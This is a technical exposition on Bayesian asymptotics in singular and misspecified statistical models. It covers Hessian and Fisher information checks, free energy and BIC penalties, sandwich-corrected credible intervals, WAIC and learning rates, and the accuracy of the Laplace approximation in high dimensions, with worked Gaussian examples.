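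The assumption that all densities are positive on the same set also matters. For the uniform distribution on [0, w], the score is −1/w throughout the interval, so its variance is zero. Yet w can be estimated more accurately than in a regular model, because the largest of n observations is within about w/n of the true w. The expected loss is infinite below the true value and rises linearly above it, so it has a corner at the minimum instead of a flat bottom.

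### Checking I and J separately in a misspecified model

When q lies outside the model, linear independence of the scores implies that I is invertible, but J may still be singular. In the earlier Cauchy example, where q puts probability 1/2 on each of −1 and 1, J = 0 at w0 = 0. The score 2x/(1 + x²) equals 1 or −1 there, so I = 1.

In this example the posterior is also much narrower than the error of ŵ. With a million observations and x̄ = 0.001, ŵ is about 0.126. The curvature of L_n at ŵ is about 3ŵ²/2, or 0.024, so the posterior standard deviation is about 0.0065, which puts ŵ about 19 standard deviations from the optimum.

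I can also be singular when J is not. Fit a Gaussian with unknown mean μ and log variance ρ to data that are −1 or 1 with equal probability. The optimum is μ = 0 and ρ = 0, and the scores there are x and (x² − 1)/2. The second score is zero for both possible values of x. Hence

I = diag(1, 0) and J = diag(1, ½).

Condition 4 holds, so the posterior is asymptotically Gaussian and the free energy has its usual form. The estimate of ρ is log(1 − x̄²), and the sandwich covariance J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n gives it zero variance at order 1/n. The estimate's error is of order 1/n, which for large n is much smaller than the posterior standard deviation of ρ, √(2/n).

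I and J can agree even when the model is wrong. *Asymptotic Efficiency of Maximum Likelihood Estimators Under Misspecified Models* (2012) cites an example from White (1982) with the Gaussian family, where the two matrices agree whenever the third and fourth central moments of q are 0 and 3σ⁴. Many non-Gaussian distributions have these moments.

### Uniqueness and invertibility are independent

An invertible J rules out other optima only in a neighbourhood of w0, and a unique optimum can have a singular J. All four combinations occur in Gaussian models with variance 1:

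| Mean of the model | True mean | Optimal set | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| w² | 1 | −1 and 1 | 4 at both |
| w³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab, with parameters a and b | 0 | The lines a = 0 and b = 0 | Singular everywhere on the lines |

The exception, as we saw earlier, is that a continuous curve of optima always makes J singular.

### The model N(w³, 1)

In the third row of the table, different values of w give different means, so the model is globally identifiable. The expected loss is a constant plus w⁶/2. Its only minimum is at 0, where its first five derivatives are zero, so the Hessian is not invertible there.

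The empirical loss is a constant plus (w³ − x̄)²/2, so ŵ is the cube root of x̄. Since x̄ is typically about 1/√n in size, ŵ is about n^(−1/6) in size. At n = 1,000 this is 0.32, whereas 1/√n is 0.03. This agrees with a general result of Rotnitzky and colleagues that the error in a one-parameter model is of order n^(−1/(2s)) if the first s − 1 derivatives of log p vanish at the true parameter for almost every x and the s-th does not. Here s = 3, because the third derivative at w = 0 is 6x.

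The posterior has the same width. Rescale to t = n^(1/6)w and write z = √n x̄, which is a standard Gaussian variable. If the prior density φ is continuous and positive at 0, the posterior density of t is approximately proportional to

exp(−½(t³ − z)²).

This curve is not Gaussian for any z, and its shape varies from sample to sample no matter how large n is. When x̄ = 0, it is the flat-topped curve exp(−t⁶/2), and the posterior standard deviation of w at n = 1,000 is about 0.20.

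The substitution dw = n^(−1/6) dt also gives the free energy:

F_n = n L_n(ŵ) + (1/6) log n + a term bounded in probability.

BIC's penalty here is ½ log n, which is too large by (1/3) log n. At n = 1,000 the excess is 2.3, so BIC underestimates the marginal likelihood by a factor of ten.

A likelihood ratio test would not reveal the problem. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from fitting w instead of fixing it at 0 is n x̄², which has the usual chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Rotnitzky and colleagues prove that the test statistic has this distribution asymptotically whenever s is odd.

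### Changing coordinates moves the failure to the prior

It is tempting to set u = w³. The model becomes N(u, 1), with Hessian 1 at u = 0, and the estimate of u is x̄, with an error of order 1/√n. But the prior has to change too. Since dw = ⅓|u|^(−2/3) du, the prior density of u is

⅓ |u|^(−2/3) φ(u^(1/3)),

which goes to infinity at u = 0. Condition 6 now fails instead of condition 4, and Miller's theorems still do not apply.

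The free energy cannot change, because the marginal likelihood is the same integral in either coordinate. With u = v/√n, the differential contributes n^(−1/2) and the prior contributes n^(1/3), so the integral is again of order n^(−1/6). A formula in *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) gives the same exponent in both coordinates. For one parameter, if the excess loss behaves like w^(2k) near 0 and the prior density like |w|^h, the learning coefficient λ is (h + 1)/(2k). The w coordinate has k = 3 and h = 0, and the u coordinate has k = 1 and h = −2/3. Both give 1/6. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states the invariance for analytic changes of coordinates in any number of dimensions, provided the Jacobian becomes part of the prior. (The inverse of w³ is not analytic at 0, so here we rely on direct substitution.)

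A prior uniform in u is a different prior, and it makes the problem regular. The table below gives F_n − n L_n(ŵ) for samples with x̄ = 0.

| Prior | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform for w in [−1, 1] | 1.11 | 2.26 | (1/6) log n |
| Uniform for u in [−1, 1] | 3.23 | 6.68 | ½ log n |

In the w coordinate the second prior has density 3w²/2, which is zero at the singular point. It is also Jeffreys' prior for this model, because it is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, 9w⁴. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) notes that Jeffreys' prior is always zero at singularities and that λ is then at least d/2. So a change of coordinates restores the ½ log n penalty only if the analyst also adopts a prior that is zero at the singular point.

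### Symbolic and numerical rank

For a realisable model, start with algebra. In a regression with mean f(x, w) and Gaussian noise of variance 1, the score is the residual times ∇f, so J = E[∇f ∇fᵀ], and it is enough to check whether the partial derivatives of f are linearly dependent as functions of x. Two examples show the possible outcomes:

- **f = abx.** The derivatives are bx and ax, which are multiples of each other. The rank is 1 everywhere except at a = b = 0, where it is 0. By Rothenberg's theorem the model is not locally identifiable at any point where the rank is constant, and indeed only the product ab matters.
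- **f = a exp(−bx).** The derivatives are exp(−bx) and −ax exp(−bx). If x takes at least two values, they are independent unless a = 0. The rank is 2 except on that line, so the question is whether w0 lies on it.

In larger models, computer algebra can evaluate the matrix's rank in exact arithmetic at a randomly chosen parameter. If the scores depend analytically on w, this gives, with probability one, the highest rank the matrix attains anywhere. A deficient rank at a random point means some parameters are redundant. Even if the rank is full there, it may still drop at special points, which can be found, for instance, by solving for where the determinant is zero.

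This method also finds redundancies under misspecification, since a curve of identical distributions has constant loss whatever q is. But it cannot establish that J is invertible, as the Cauchy example shows. We need second derivatives averaged over q, or over the data, to establish that.

The numerical check uses the observed Hessian H_n, the matrix of second derivatives of L_n at ŵ. It is best computed by automatic differentiation if possible, because finite differences of a loss near 1 typically have errors of about 10⁻⁸ in double precision. If the smallest eigenvalue is clearly negative, ŵ is not a minimum and the optimiser has not finished. Eigenvalues depend on units. For example, measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres divides the corresponding curvature by a million. The eigenvalues are therefore best compared after rescaling each parameter by a plausible range, such as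 its prior standard deviation.

Watanabe gives the sampling error of the Hessian at a fixed parameter as order 1/√n. For the smallest eigenvalue, let v be its unit eigenvector and compute

hᵢ = −vᵀ∇² log p(Xi|ŵ) v

for each observation. The average of the hᵢ is the eigenvalue, and their standard deviation divided by √n is an approximate standard error. (This ignores the error in ŵ, which one can include by refitting the model to bootstrap samples.)

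The Hessian from a single fit can be misleading. In the N(w³, 1) example, the observed Hessian is 9ŵ⁴, which is positive whenever x̄ ≠ 0. The next table uses x̄ = 1/√n and a sample variance of 1.

| n | Observed Hessian | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 100,000 | 0.0042 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |

The observed Hessian and its standard error both shrink like n^(−2/3), so their ratio is 1.5 at every n, or 1.5|z| for a general sample. In a regular model, the eigenvalue levels off and the ratio grows like √n, so it would be ten times larger at n = 100,000 than at n = 1,000. Repeating the fit at several sample sizes and plotting the smallest eigenvalue against n on logarithmic axes therefore helps distinguish the two cases. If no more data are available, we can use random subsamples, or simulate larger samples from the fitted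 model and from any nearby parameter where we can show algebraically that the rank drops. If parameters are redundant, the smallest eigenvalue is zero at every n, apart from rounding error.

No finite sample can distinguish a zero eigenvalue from a sufficiently small one. If the true value of w were 0.1, the true mean would be 0.001 and J would be 0.0009. The noise in x̄ exceeds that mean until n reaches about a million. Smaller samples would therefore give nearly the same results as w = 0, although the model is regular at w = 0.1.

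### A Gaussian prior hides a singular Hessian

Software for Laplace approximations often reports the Hessian of the negative log posterior, n L_n(w) − log φ(w). A Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ in every direction adds 1/τ² to each eigenvalue. If n L_n is flat in some direction, the corresponding posterior eigenvalue is 1/τ². This is positive at every n, so matrix inversion succeeds and the program gives no warning.

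Suppose the model is N(w³, 1), the prior on w is standard Gaussian, and x̄ = 0. Up to an additive constant, the negative log posterior is n w⁶/2 + w²/2. Its minimum is at w = 0, where its second derivative is 1 for every n, so Laplace's method approximates the posterior by the prior. The actual posterior standard deviation is about 0.20 at n = 1,000 and 0.06 at n = 1,000,000, while Laplace's method gives 1 in both cases. It also estimates F_n − n L_n(ŵ) as 0, when the correct values are 1.36 and 2.49. For other values of x̄, w = 0 is still a local minimum with second derivative 1, and an optimiser that starts there stays there.

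Laplace's method can be exact even when Condition 4 fails, as in the model N(a + b, 1) with independent Gaussian priors of equal variance on a and b. The posterior is exactly Gaussian, so the method is exact if it uses the posterior Hessian. However, the posterior for a − b is the same as its prior at every n, and BIC counts one parameter too many.

Computing the eigenvalues of the log-likelihood's Hessian and the log posterior's Hessian separately shows whether the second is invertible only because of the prior. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, give error bounds for a Gaussian centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, which uses the first Hessian, and for one centred at the posterior mode, which uses the second. In a regular model, the two Hessians per observation differ by order 1/n, so they should agree closely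 in large samples. Another test is to double the prior scale τ and refit. If the posterior standard deviation in some direction also doubles, the width in that direction comes from the prior.

### Substitutes for the Hessian

Second derivatives are expensive in large models, so programs often compute a matrix that needs only first derivatives. The empirical Fisher matrix is the average of ∇log p(Xi|ŵ) ∇log p(Xi|ŵ)ᵀ, which estimates I, not J. For regression with squared loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix comes from dropping one term of the Hessian. With unit noise variance,

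J = E[∇f ∇fᵀ] − E[(y − f) ∇²f],

and Gauss-Newton keeps only E[∇f ∇fᵀ]. The omitted term is zero if f(x, w0) is the true mean of y given x, or if f is linear in w. Otherwise the two matrices can differ, and either one can be singular when the other is not. The same formulas apply to models of a mean without any inputs x:

| Model | True distribution | J | I | Gauss-Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(w, 1) | Mean 0, variance 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
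| N(w², 1) | N(−1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance and mean (cos w, sin w) | Standard Gaussian | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the model's mean cannot be negative, so the best fit is w = 0. The derivative of w² is zero there, so both substitutes are zero and wrongly suggest a singular Hessian. The expected loss is (w² + 1)²/2 plus a constant, and its second derivative at w = 0 is 2, so q is regular. The error in the third row is more dangerous because both substitutes equal 1, which suggests a well-determined parameter, even though L is constant, as we saw when checking uniqueness.

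The empirical Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices also have no negative eigenvalues, even at a saddle point, so they cannot reveal that an optimiser has stopped at one. The empirical Fisher matrix has rank at most n, the number of observations, so it is singular whenever the model has more than n parameters, even if J is invertible. If the full Hessian is too large to store, automatic differentiation can still compute its product with a vector in a few times the time needed for a gradient. Computing this product for a direction that appears flat under a substitute matrix gives the true curvature in that direction.

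## When the model is wrong: prediction error and credible intervals

A model can pass all the checks in the last three sections and still not contain q. Miller proves that an exponential family meets every assumption of his Theorem 5 with probability one if its natural parameters are identifiable and range over an open set, and some member has the same mean of t(x) as q. The posterior then becomes Gaussian and the free energy formula holds, even if q and that member differ in most other ways. But the width of the Gaussian may not match the error of the estimate.

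Take the model N(w, 1) with a flat prior on w, and let the data come from N(0, 4). As in the first section, w0 = 0, J = 1 and I = 4. The posterior is exactly N(x̄, 1/n), so the 95 percent credible interval is x̄ ± 1.96/√n. The sample mean x̄ has variance 4/n, however, so the interval contains 0 only when a standard Gaussian variable is below 0.98 in absolute value. That happens in about 67 percent of samples, whether n is ten or a million. (A flat prior on the whole line is not a probability density, but a very wide Gaussian prior gives nearly the same posterior.)

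### The Gaussian limit when q lies outside the model

The same mismatch occurs in general. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the total variation distance between the posterior and N(ŵ, J⁻¹/n) tends to zero in probability, for a consistent ŵ. For independent data they assume:

1. The expected loss L has a minimum at an interior point w0 and a second-order expansion there with positive definite J.
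2. The log density is differentiable in w at w0. Near w0, it changes by at most m(x)|w − w′| between w and w′, where m² has a finite mean under q.
3. The prior density is continuous and positive near w0.
4. For every sequence M_n that tends to infinity, the posterior probability of the ball of radius M_n/√n around w0 tends to one.

Uniqueness and consistency enter through the last assumption. Kleijn and van der Vaart derive it from consistent tests, as in the realisable theorem, but suitable tests are harder to find here. Multiplying q by the likelihood ratio p(x|w)/p(x|w0) no longer gives p(x|w), but a measure with density q(x)p(x|w)/p(x|w0), whose total mass need not be one. In the example, the mass is exp(3w²/2) for one observation and exp(3nw²/2) for n. A test that rejects w0 when |x̄| > ε/2 still works, because the mass in its acceptance region is at most exp(−nε²/32) whenever |w| ≥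 ε. For compact W, suitable tests exist if w0 is unique and the likelihood ratios vary continuously with w in mean absolute difference under q.

The derivation also requires exponential moments of m and an invertible I. Miller's theorems require neither.

The estimate ŵ, however, has the sandwich covariance J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior mean and median have the same limiting distribution as ŵ if the prior has enough finite moments, so using either in place of ŵ does not remove the mismatch.

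Miller's Theorem 8 gives a condition for credible sets to have correct asymptotic coverage. Suppose that √n(ŵ − w0) converges in distribution to a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C1, and that the posterior of √n(w − ŵ) converges in total variation to a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C2. Take convex credible sets whose posterior probability tends to ρ and which, after the same centring and scaling, converge to a fixed set of finite, nonzero volume. If C1 = C2, the sets contain w0 with probability tending to ρ. Here C1 = J⁻¹IJ⁻¹ and C2 = J⁻¹, so the condition is I = J. Miller does not apply the theorem to the paper's examples because he expects the condition to hold there only under correct specification or in special circumstances.

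In a model with several parameters, credible intervals can have the correct coverage for only some of them. An example is a Gaussian model with unknown mean μ and log variance ρ when q is a double exponential distribution with variance 1. Then J = diag(1, ½) and I = diag(1, 5/4). The interval for μ has the correct coverage. For ρ, the posterior variance is 2/n and the variance of the estimate is 5/n, so a 95 percent interval covers the optimum in about 78 percent of samples. If q is uniform with the same variance, the variance of the estimate is 0.8/n and the coverage for ρ is about 99.8 percent.

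### Expected loss on new data and on the sample

For prediction, the mismatch between I and J has a different effect. Let S = L(w0), and let T_n be the training loss, the average of −log p_n(Xi) over the sample itself, where p_n is the predictive distribution. Watanabe expands both E[G_n] and E[T_n] to order 1/n in terms of two constants:

λ = d/2 and ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹).

Let f(x, w) = log(p(x|w0)/p(x|w)) be the extra loss defined earlier. The predictive density at x is p(x|w0) times the posterior average of exp(−f). Posterior draws lie within order 1/√n of w0, so f is small and

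−log p_n(x) ≈ −log p(x|w0) + E_post[f] − ½ Var_post[f],

where E_post and Var_post are the mean and variance over the posterior. The error is of smaller order than 1/n.

**New data.** Averaged over a new x, f becomes L(w) − L(w0), which is about ½(w − w0)ᵀJ(w − w0). Over samples and draws, (w − w0)(w − w0)ᵀ has mean J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n + J⁻¹/n, so this term contributes (ν + λ)/n. For the variance term, f is approximately −s(x)ᵀ(w − w0), where s is the score. Its posterior variance is s(x)ᵀJ⁻¹s(x)/n, which averages tr(IJ⁻¹)/n. Half of that is ν/n, and the two ν terms cancel:

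E[G_n] = S + λ/n + o(1/n) = S + d/(2n) + o(1/n).

**The sample.** Averaged over the observations, f becomes L_n(w) − L_n(w0). Relative to its minimum at ŵ, L_n is higher by λ/n on average at a posterior draw, and by ν/n on average at w0. The first term is therefore (λ − ν)/n instead of (λ + ν)/n, while the variance term is unchanged:

E[T_n] = S + (λ − 2ν)/n + o(1/n).

In the example, ν = 2 and λ = ½, so the expansions give expected losses of S + 1/(2n) on new data and S − 7/(2n) on the sample. The predictive distribution is N(x̄, 1 + 1/n), so both losses can also be computed exactly. At n = 100, the exact values of E[G_n] − S and E[T_n] − S are 0.00498 and −0.0346, compared with 0.005 and −0.035 from the expansions.

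The derivation uses all three main conditions. Uniqueness allows a single w0 in f. If the posterior were split between two optimal distributions, the variance of f would not shrink, and the 1/√n term found for two optima would appear. Consistency justifies the quadratic expansions. The Hessian must be invertible because its inverse appears in the posterior covariance, in the sandwich and in ν, and the product JJ⁻¹ turns the posterior's spread into the parameter count d.

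Watanabe also covers posteriors in which the likelihood has an exponent β > 0:

E[G_n] = S + ν/n + (λ − ν)/(nβ) + o(1/n)

E[T_n] = S − ν/n + (λ − ν)/(nβ) + o(1/n)

Letting β go to infinity gives the plug-in prediction p(x|ŵ), whose expected loss is S + ν/n. The next table compares this prediction with the ordinary posterior's for data from N(0, σ²).

| σ² | Coverage of the 95 percent interval | Bayes loss above S | Plug-in loss above S |
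|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99 percent | 1/(2n) | 1/(8n) |
| 1 | 95 percent | 1/(2n) | 1/(2n) |
| 4 | 67 percent | 1/(2n) | 2/n |
| 100 | 16 percent | 1/(2n) | 50/n |

Bayesian prediction is better than plug-in prediction when tr(IJ⁻¹) > d and worse when tr(IJ⁻¹) < d. Watanabe's general statement reverses these inequalities, but his worked example agrees with the formula. The Bayes column is constant, so the d/(2n) formula does not show that the credible intervals are wrong. S does depend on σ², and it is very large when σ² = 100.

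### The Takeuchi criterion and the functional variance

For every β, the expected gap between the two losses is 2ν/n = tr(IJ⁻¹)/n. Takeuchi derived this correction for maximum likelihood in 1976, and the Takeuchi information criterion (TIC) adds an estimate of it to the training loss. In the realisable case the trace equals d, which gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC). In the example, AIC adds 1/n where the correct amount is 4/n, so on average it underestimates the loss on new data by 3/n.

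The usual estimate of the trace is TIC_n = tr(I_n J_n⁻¹), where I_n is the average of ∇log p(Xi|ŵ) ∇log p(Xi|ŵ)ᵀ and J_n is the Hessian of L_n at ŵ. Watanabe's alternative requires neither matrix. His functional variance is

V = Σ Var_post[log p(Xi|w)],

which we can compute from posterior samples. Near ŵ, log p(Xi|w) is roughly linear in w, and its posterior variance is the squared gradient weighted by J_n⁻¹/(nβ). Summing over i gives βV ≈ tr(I_n J_n⁻¹). Watanabe proves that βV and TIC_n differ by order 1/n, although each differs from tr(IJ⁻¹) by order 1/√n. In the example β = 1, TIC_n is the sample variance σ̂² (with divisor n), and V is exactly σ̂² + 1/(2n).

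The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) is nT_n + βV. Its average over samples differs from that of nG_n by an amount that tends to zero, and it remains usable for singular models, where TIC does not exist. At n = 100 in the example, T_n + V/n averages S + 0.00502, and G_n averages S + 0.00498.

Watanabe stresses that this equality holds only on average. At n = 100, G_n − T_n has mean 0.04 and standard deviation 0.28, whereas V/n is always close to 0.04. WAIC is therefore a poor estimate of a single model's loss at this sample size. Most of the noise comes from L_n(w0), and much of it cancels when we compare two similar models on the same data.

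### The case for correcting the posterior

If w0 is the quantity of interest, an interval with 67 percent coverage leads to bad decisions. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, shows that decisions about w0 generally have lower asymptotic risk, meaning average cost over repeated samples, if we replace the posterior with N(ŵ, J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n). For instance, suppose that underestimating w0 costs 19 per unit and overestimating it costs 1. The best action is then to report the 95th percentile of our distribution for w0. In the example, the ordinary posterior leads to an average cost of 6.27/√n and the corrected one to 4.12/√n. (For squared error both lead to x̄, and the correction makes no difference.)

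One way to make the correction is to stretch the posterior draws, replacing each w by ŵ + A(w − ŵ), where AJ⁻¹Aᵀ = J⁻¹IJ⁻¹. In the example A = 2. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) develops a method of this type for posteriors built from general loss functions, with asymptotically correct coverage for every exponent in a fixed compact range. The method requires a fixed number of parameters, an interior optimum and an invertible Hessian, so it does not apply to singular models. Stretching can also move draws outside a constrained parameter space.

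Raising the likelihood to a power η, known as the learning rate, multiplies the posterior covariance by about 1/η. With one parameter, η = J/I gives the sandwich variance. Setting β = J/I in Watanabe's expansion shows that this choice also lowers the expected loss on new data, by (1 − I/J)²/(2n). In the example, η = ¼ and the expected loss falls from S + 1/(2n) to S − 4/n. The loss can fall below S because the wider posterior widens the predictive distribution, bringing it closer to the true N(0, 4).

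With several parameters, a single η usually cannot match a whole matrix. Bochkina reviews several compromises, including Holmes and Walker's choice η = tr(JI⁻¹J)/tr(J). For the Gaussian model with double exponential data, this gives η = 0.8, which raises the coverage for ρ from 78 to 83 percent but also raises the coverage for μ, which was already correct, to 97 percent.

Bootstrap methods avoid estimating I and J. The loss-likelihood bootstrap repeatedly gives the observations random weights and minimises the weighted loss. Its draws have the sandwich covariance asymptotically, but the method cannot incorporate a given prior. BayesBag averages the posteriors from many bootstrap samples. With bootstrap samples of size n, its covariance is (J⁻¹ + J⁻¹IJ⁻¹)/n, which is 5/n in the example, and the coverage is 97 percent.

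*Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) also proposes keeping the posterior and reporting a separate standard error. The infinitesimal jackknife measures how much a posterior mean would move if one observation had slightly more weight. To first order, this is the posterior covariance between the parameter and that observation's log density. In the example, the covariance for observation i is (Xi − x̄)/n, and the squares of these covariances sum to σ̂²/n. This sum estimates the correct variance, 4/n, using only posterior draws.

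In simulations, correction often improves coverage, but not always. *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (2026) reports correct coverage after a sandwich correction in models with a single level of grouped random effects. In *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026), the correction moves coverage towards the nominal 90 percent in most cases. It does not help when the estimator is biased, because the interval is then in the wrong place.

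### The case for leaving it alone

Correct coverage of w0 is of little use if w0 is not the quantity of interest. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) makes this objection to inference about best-fitting parameters in economics, and quotes White's 1982 warning that an estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest." Suppose we fit N(w, 1) to exponential data with mean 1 but want the median, which is 0.693. The data have variance 1, as the model assumes, so I = J and the credible interval for w0 has the right coverage asymptotically. But at n = 100 it contains the median in only about 13 percent of samples, and no adjustment of the covariance addresses this.

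Walker (2013), in *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*, defends applying the ordinary Bayes update to a model known to be wrong, treating the model's distributions as guesses about where the next observation will fall. On that view, the posterior is not meant to describe the sampling error of ŵ. Müller's replacement discards the prior, which can matter in small samples, and Bochkina notes that the stretching approach has no decision-theoretic justification so far.

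Improving the model usually helps prediction far more than tempering does. The divergence from N(0, 4) to N(0, 1) is 0.807. Making the variance a parameter removes all of it and adds about 1/(2n) in estimation error, whereas tempering with η = ¼ reduces prediction error by only 4.5/n, or 0.045 at n = 100. A better model is therefore the obvious first choice when one is available. Otherwise, if w0 has a useful meaning, the case for reporting sandwich errors seems strong, because the uncorrected interval has no frequentist guarantee.

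### Recent work on learning rates and hierarchical models

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, choose the learning rate η from held-out data, with separate criteria for estimation and prediction. For estimation, they use the joint predictive density of all held-out points. When there are many such points, this density is roughly proportional to the posterior density at w0. For prediction, they use the product of the points' individual predictive densities.

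These criteria can disagree sharply. In the example, η = ¼ maximises the average log posterior density at w0. The best η for prediction makes the predictive variance 1 + 1/(nη) equal to 4 + x̄², so this η is about 1/(3n). The posterior variance is then about 3 at every sample size, because it compensates for noise missing from the model, and the credible intervals give almost no information about w0. If η does not change with n, its value hardly affects prediction in large samples. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of this by McLatchie and colleagues, and the result agrees with the 1/(nβ) term in Watanabe's expansion.

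*Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) estimates the coverage at each η by a bootstrap with continuous random weights, then chooses the η whose estimated coverage matches the nominal level.

In hierarchical models, people often use a wrong likelihood on purpose. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, study data that depend on a hidden random function through a nonlinear transformation. Averaging over all such functions to get the exact likelihood takes a lot of computation, so they replace it with a Gaussian likelihood that has the exact mean and covariance. If no other parameter gives the same mean and covariance, w0 is the true parameter, so the objection that the posterior targets the wrong parameter does not apply.

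The 2012 theorem does not cover some of these models. In one, the log loss is quadratic in an observation with tails like a chi-squared variable's, so m(x) has no exponential moments. Koers and colleagues instead use conditions closer to the classical ones, including a gap in the loss away from w0 and control of the loss's second derivatives near w0.

The result is tested on integrals of squared, shifted Brownian motion. The variance of the misspecified posterior is close to the sandwich value, so its intervals are nearly correct without adjustment. For some parameter values the exact posterior is noticeably narrower, but computing it takes much longer and is numerically unstable. For a model based on the Schrödinger equation, the exact posterior could not be computed, so the misspecified posterior's variance is compared only with the sandwich value.

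## How much data the expansions need

The theorems behind the Gaussian posterior, BIC and the d/(2n) prediction formula all fix d and let n grow. They guarantee that the error goes to zero, but they do not give its size for 50 parameters and 1,000 observations, for example. The error can be large even in linear regression.

Take a regression with d coefficients, Gaussian noise of unknown variance σ², and nearly flat priors on the coefficients and on log σ². At the posterior mode, σ² equals the residual sum of squares divided by n. Integrating over the coefficients instead gives a posterior for σ² centred near the residual sum of squares divided by n − d. On the log scale these centres differ by about d/n, and the posterior standard deviation is about √(2/n). The Laplace approximation therefore misplaces log σ² by about d/√(2n) standard deviations. For n = 1,000:

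| Coefficients | Shift in log σ², in standard deviations | Error in the free energy | Error after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 1.15 | 0.66 | 0.011 |
| 200 | 4.99 | 10.85 | 0.75 |

The correction in the last column comes from a 2026 result described below. With 50 coefficients there are 20 observations per coefficient, but the total variation distance between the posterior and its Laplace approximation is still more than 0.4.

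### The cubic term

Three quantities control the error: the third derivatives of the loss relative to its Hessian, the smallest eigenvalue of that Hessian, and the posterior mass far from the mode. To see the effect of the third derivatives, let H be the Hessian of L_n at ŵ and substitute w = ŵ + H^(−1/2)u/√n. Ignoring the prior, the exponent becomes

n D_n(w) = ½|u|² + T(u)/(6√n) + smaller terms,

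where T(u) is the third derivative of L_n at ŵ in the direction H^(−1/2)u. The posterior density of u is then a standard Gaussian density multiplied by roughly 1 − T(u)/(6√n). The total variation distance is half the average absolute difference, so it is about

E|T(u)| / (12√n), with u standard Gaussian.

Let τ be the largest value of |T(u)| over vectors of length 1. A typical u has length √d, so T(u) could be as large as τd^(3/2). Only special directions reach that value, however. If T_ijk are the third derivatives in the new coordinates and t is the vector with components Σ_j T_ijj, then

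E[T(u)²] = 6 Σ T_ijk² + 9|t|².

Fixing one index of T_ijk leaves a d × d matrix whose eigenvalues are at most τ in absolute value. The squares of its entries sum to at most dτ², so the sum of all the T_ijk² is at most d²τ². Similarly, |t| is at most dτ. T(u) is therefore typically no larger than √15 τd, and the total variation error is at most about 0.32 τd/√n.

The regression example has an error of this order because one parameter, log σ², changes the curvature in all the other directions. If d parameters do not interact and each has its own n observations, T(u) is a sum of d independent terms and the error grows only like √(d/n).

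The free energy is more accurate because T(u) is odd, so it averages to zero under the Gaussian. The first remaining error comes from the square of T and from the fourth derivatives, so it is of order 1/n for fixed d.

### Small eigenvalues

Suppose the third derivatives of L_n in the original coordinates are at most M in every direction, and let κ be the smallest eigenvalue of H. Then τ is at most M/κ^(3/2). If κ falls by a factor of 4 and M stays the same, this bound rises by a factor of 8, and we need 64 times as much data to compensate.

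The number of observations needed can grow rapidly near a singular point. In the model N(w³, 1), H = 9ŵ⁴ and τ = 2/|ŵ|³, so the estimated total variation error is 0.27/(|ŵ|³√n). Reducing this error to 0.05 takes about 28 observations if ŵ = 1 and about 28 million if ŵ = 0.1.

### Mass far from the mode

The expansion describes only a region around the mode. Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025), in *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation*, bound the total error by τd/√n plus the probabilities that the posterior and the Gaussian assign outside the region. Here τ is the largest scaled third derivative in the region. They assume a unique mode, three derivatives, and a Hessian whose relative change from its value at the mode is at most one half within the region.

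Their proof uses an inequality that Kasprzak and colleagues first applied to this problem. If the Hessian of the negative log posterior, in the rescaled coordinates, is at least λ throughout the region, then the squared total variation distance there is at most 1/(4λ) times the average squared difference between the gradients of the two log densities. By Taylor's theorem, the gradients differ by at most τ|u|²/(2√n), and |u|² averages d under the Gaussian, so the bound on the total variation distance scales as d/√n.

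Bounding the posterior mass outside the region requires an assumption about the loss far away, because the inequality does not control that mass. A convex log loss with a Gaussian prior is enough if the third derivatives are small. Then, for r ≥ 3 + 3√d, the posterior mass beyond radius r in the rescaled coordinates is at most ⅓ exp(−(r − 3√d)²/3).

### When the dimension grows with n

Earlier theorems required more data. Spokoiny's *Bernstein - von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension* (2013) required d³/n to be small for the posterior to be close to Gaussian. Anya Katsevich's *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem* (2023) required only that d²/n be small, apart from model-dependent factors. It bounds the distance from the posterior to its Laplace approximation, then adds the distance from that approximation to the Gaussian in the theorem.

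For logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, Katsevich's *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (2023) splits the error of the Laplace approximation into a leading term of at most Cd/√n and a remainder of at most Cd²/n, both with high probability. Numerical calculations indicate that the leading term is also at least a constant times d/√n. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023), also by Katsevich, proves a lower bound of this order for a simplified logistic model. In that model, the Laplace approximation is accurate only if n is much larger than d².

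The posterior can concentrate with less data than it needs to become approximately Gaussian. With n observations and d parameters, a typical draw lies about √(d/n) from the mode if the Hessian's eigenvalues are bounded away from zero, so n only has to be much larger than d. When n is between d and d², the posterior can be narrow and still far from Gaussian.

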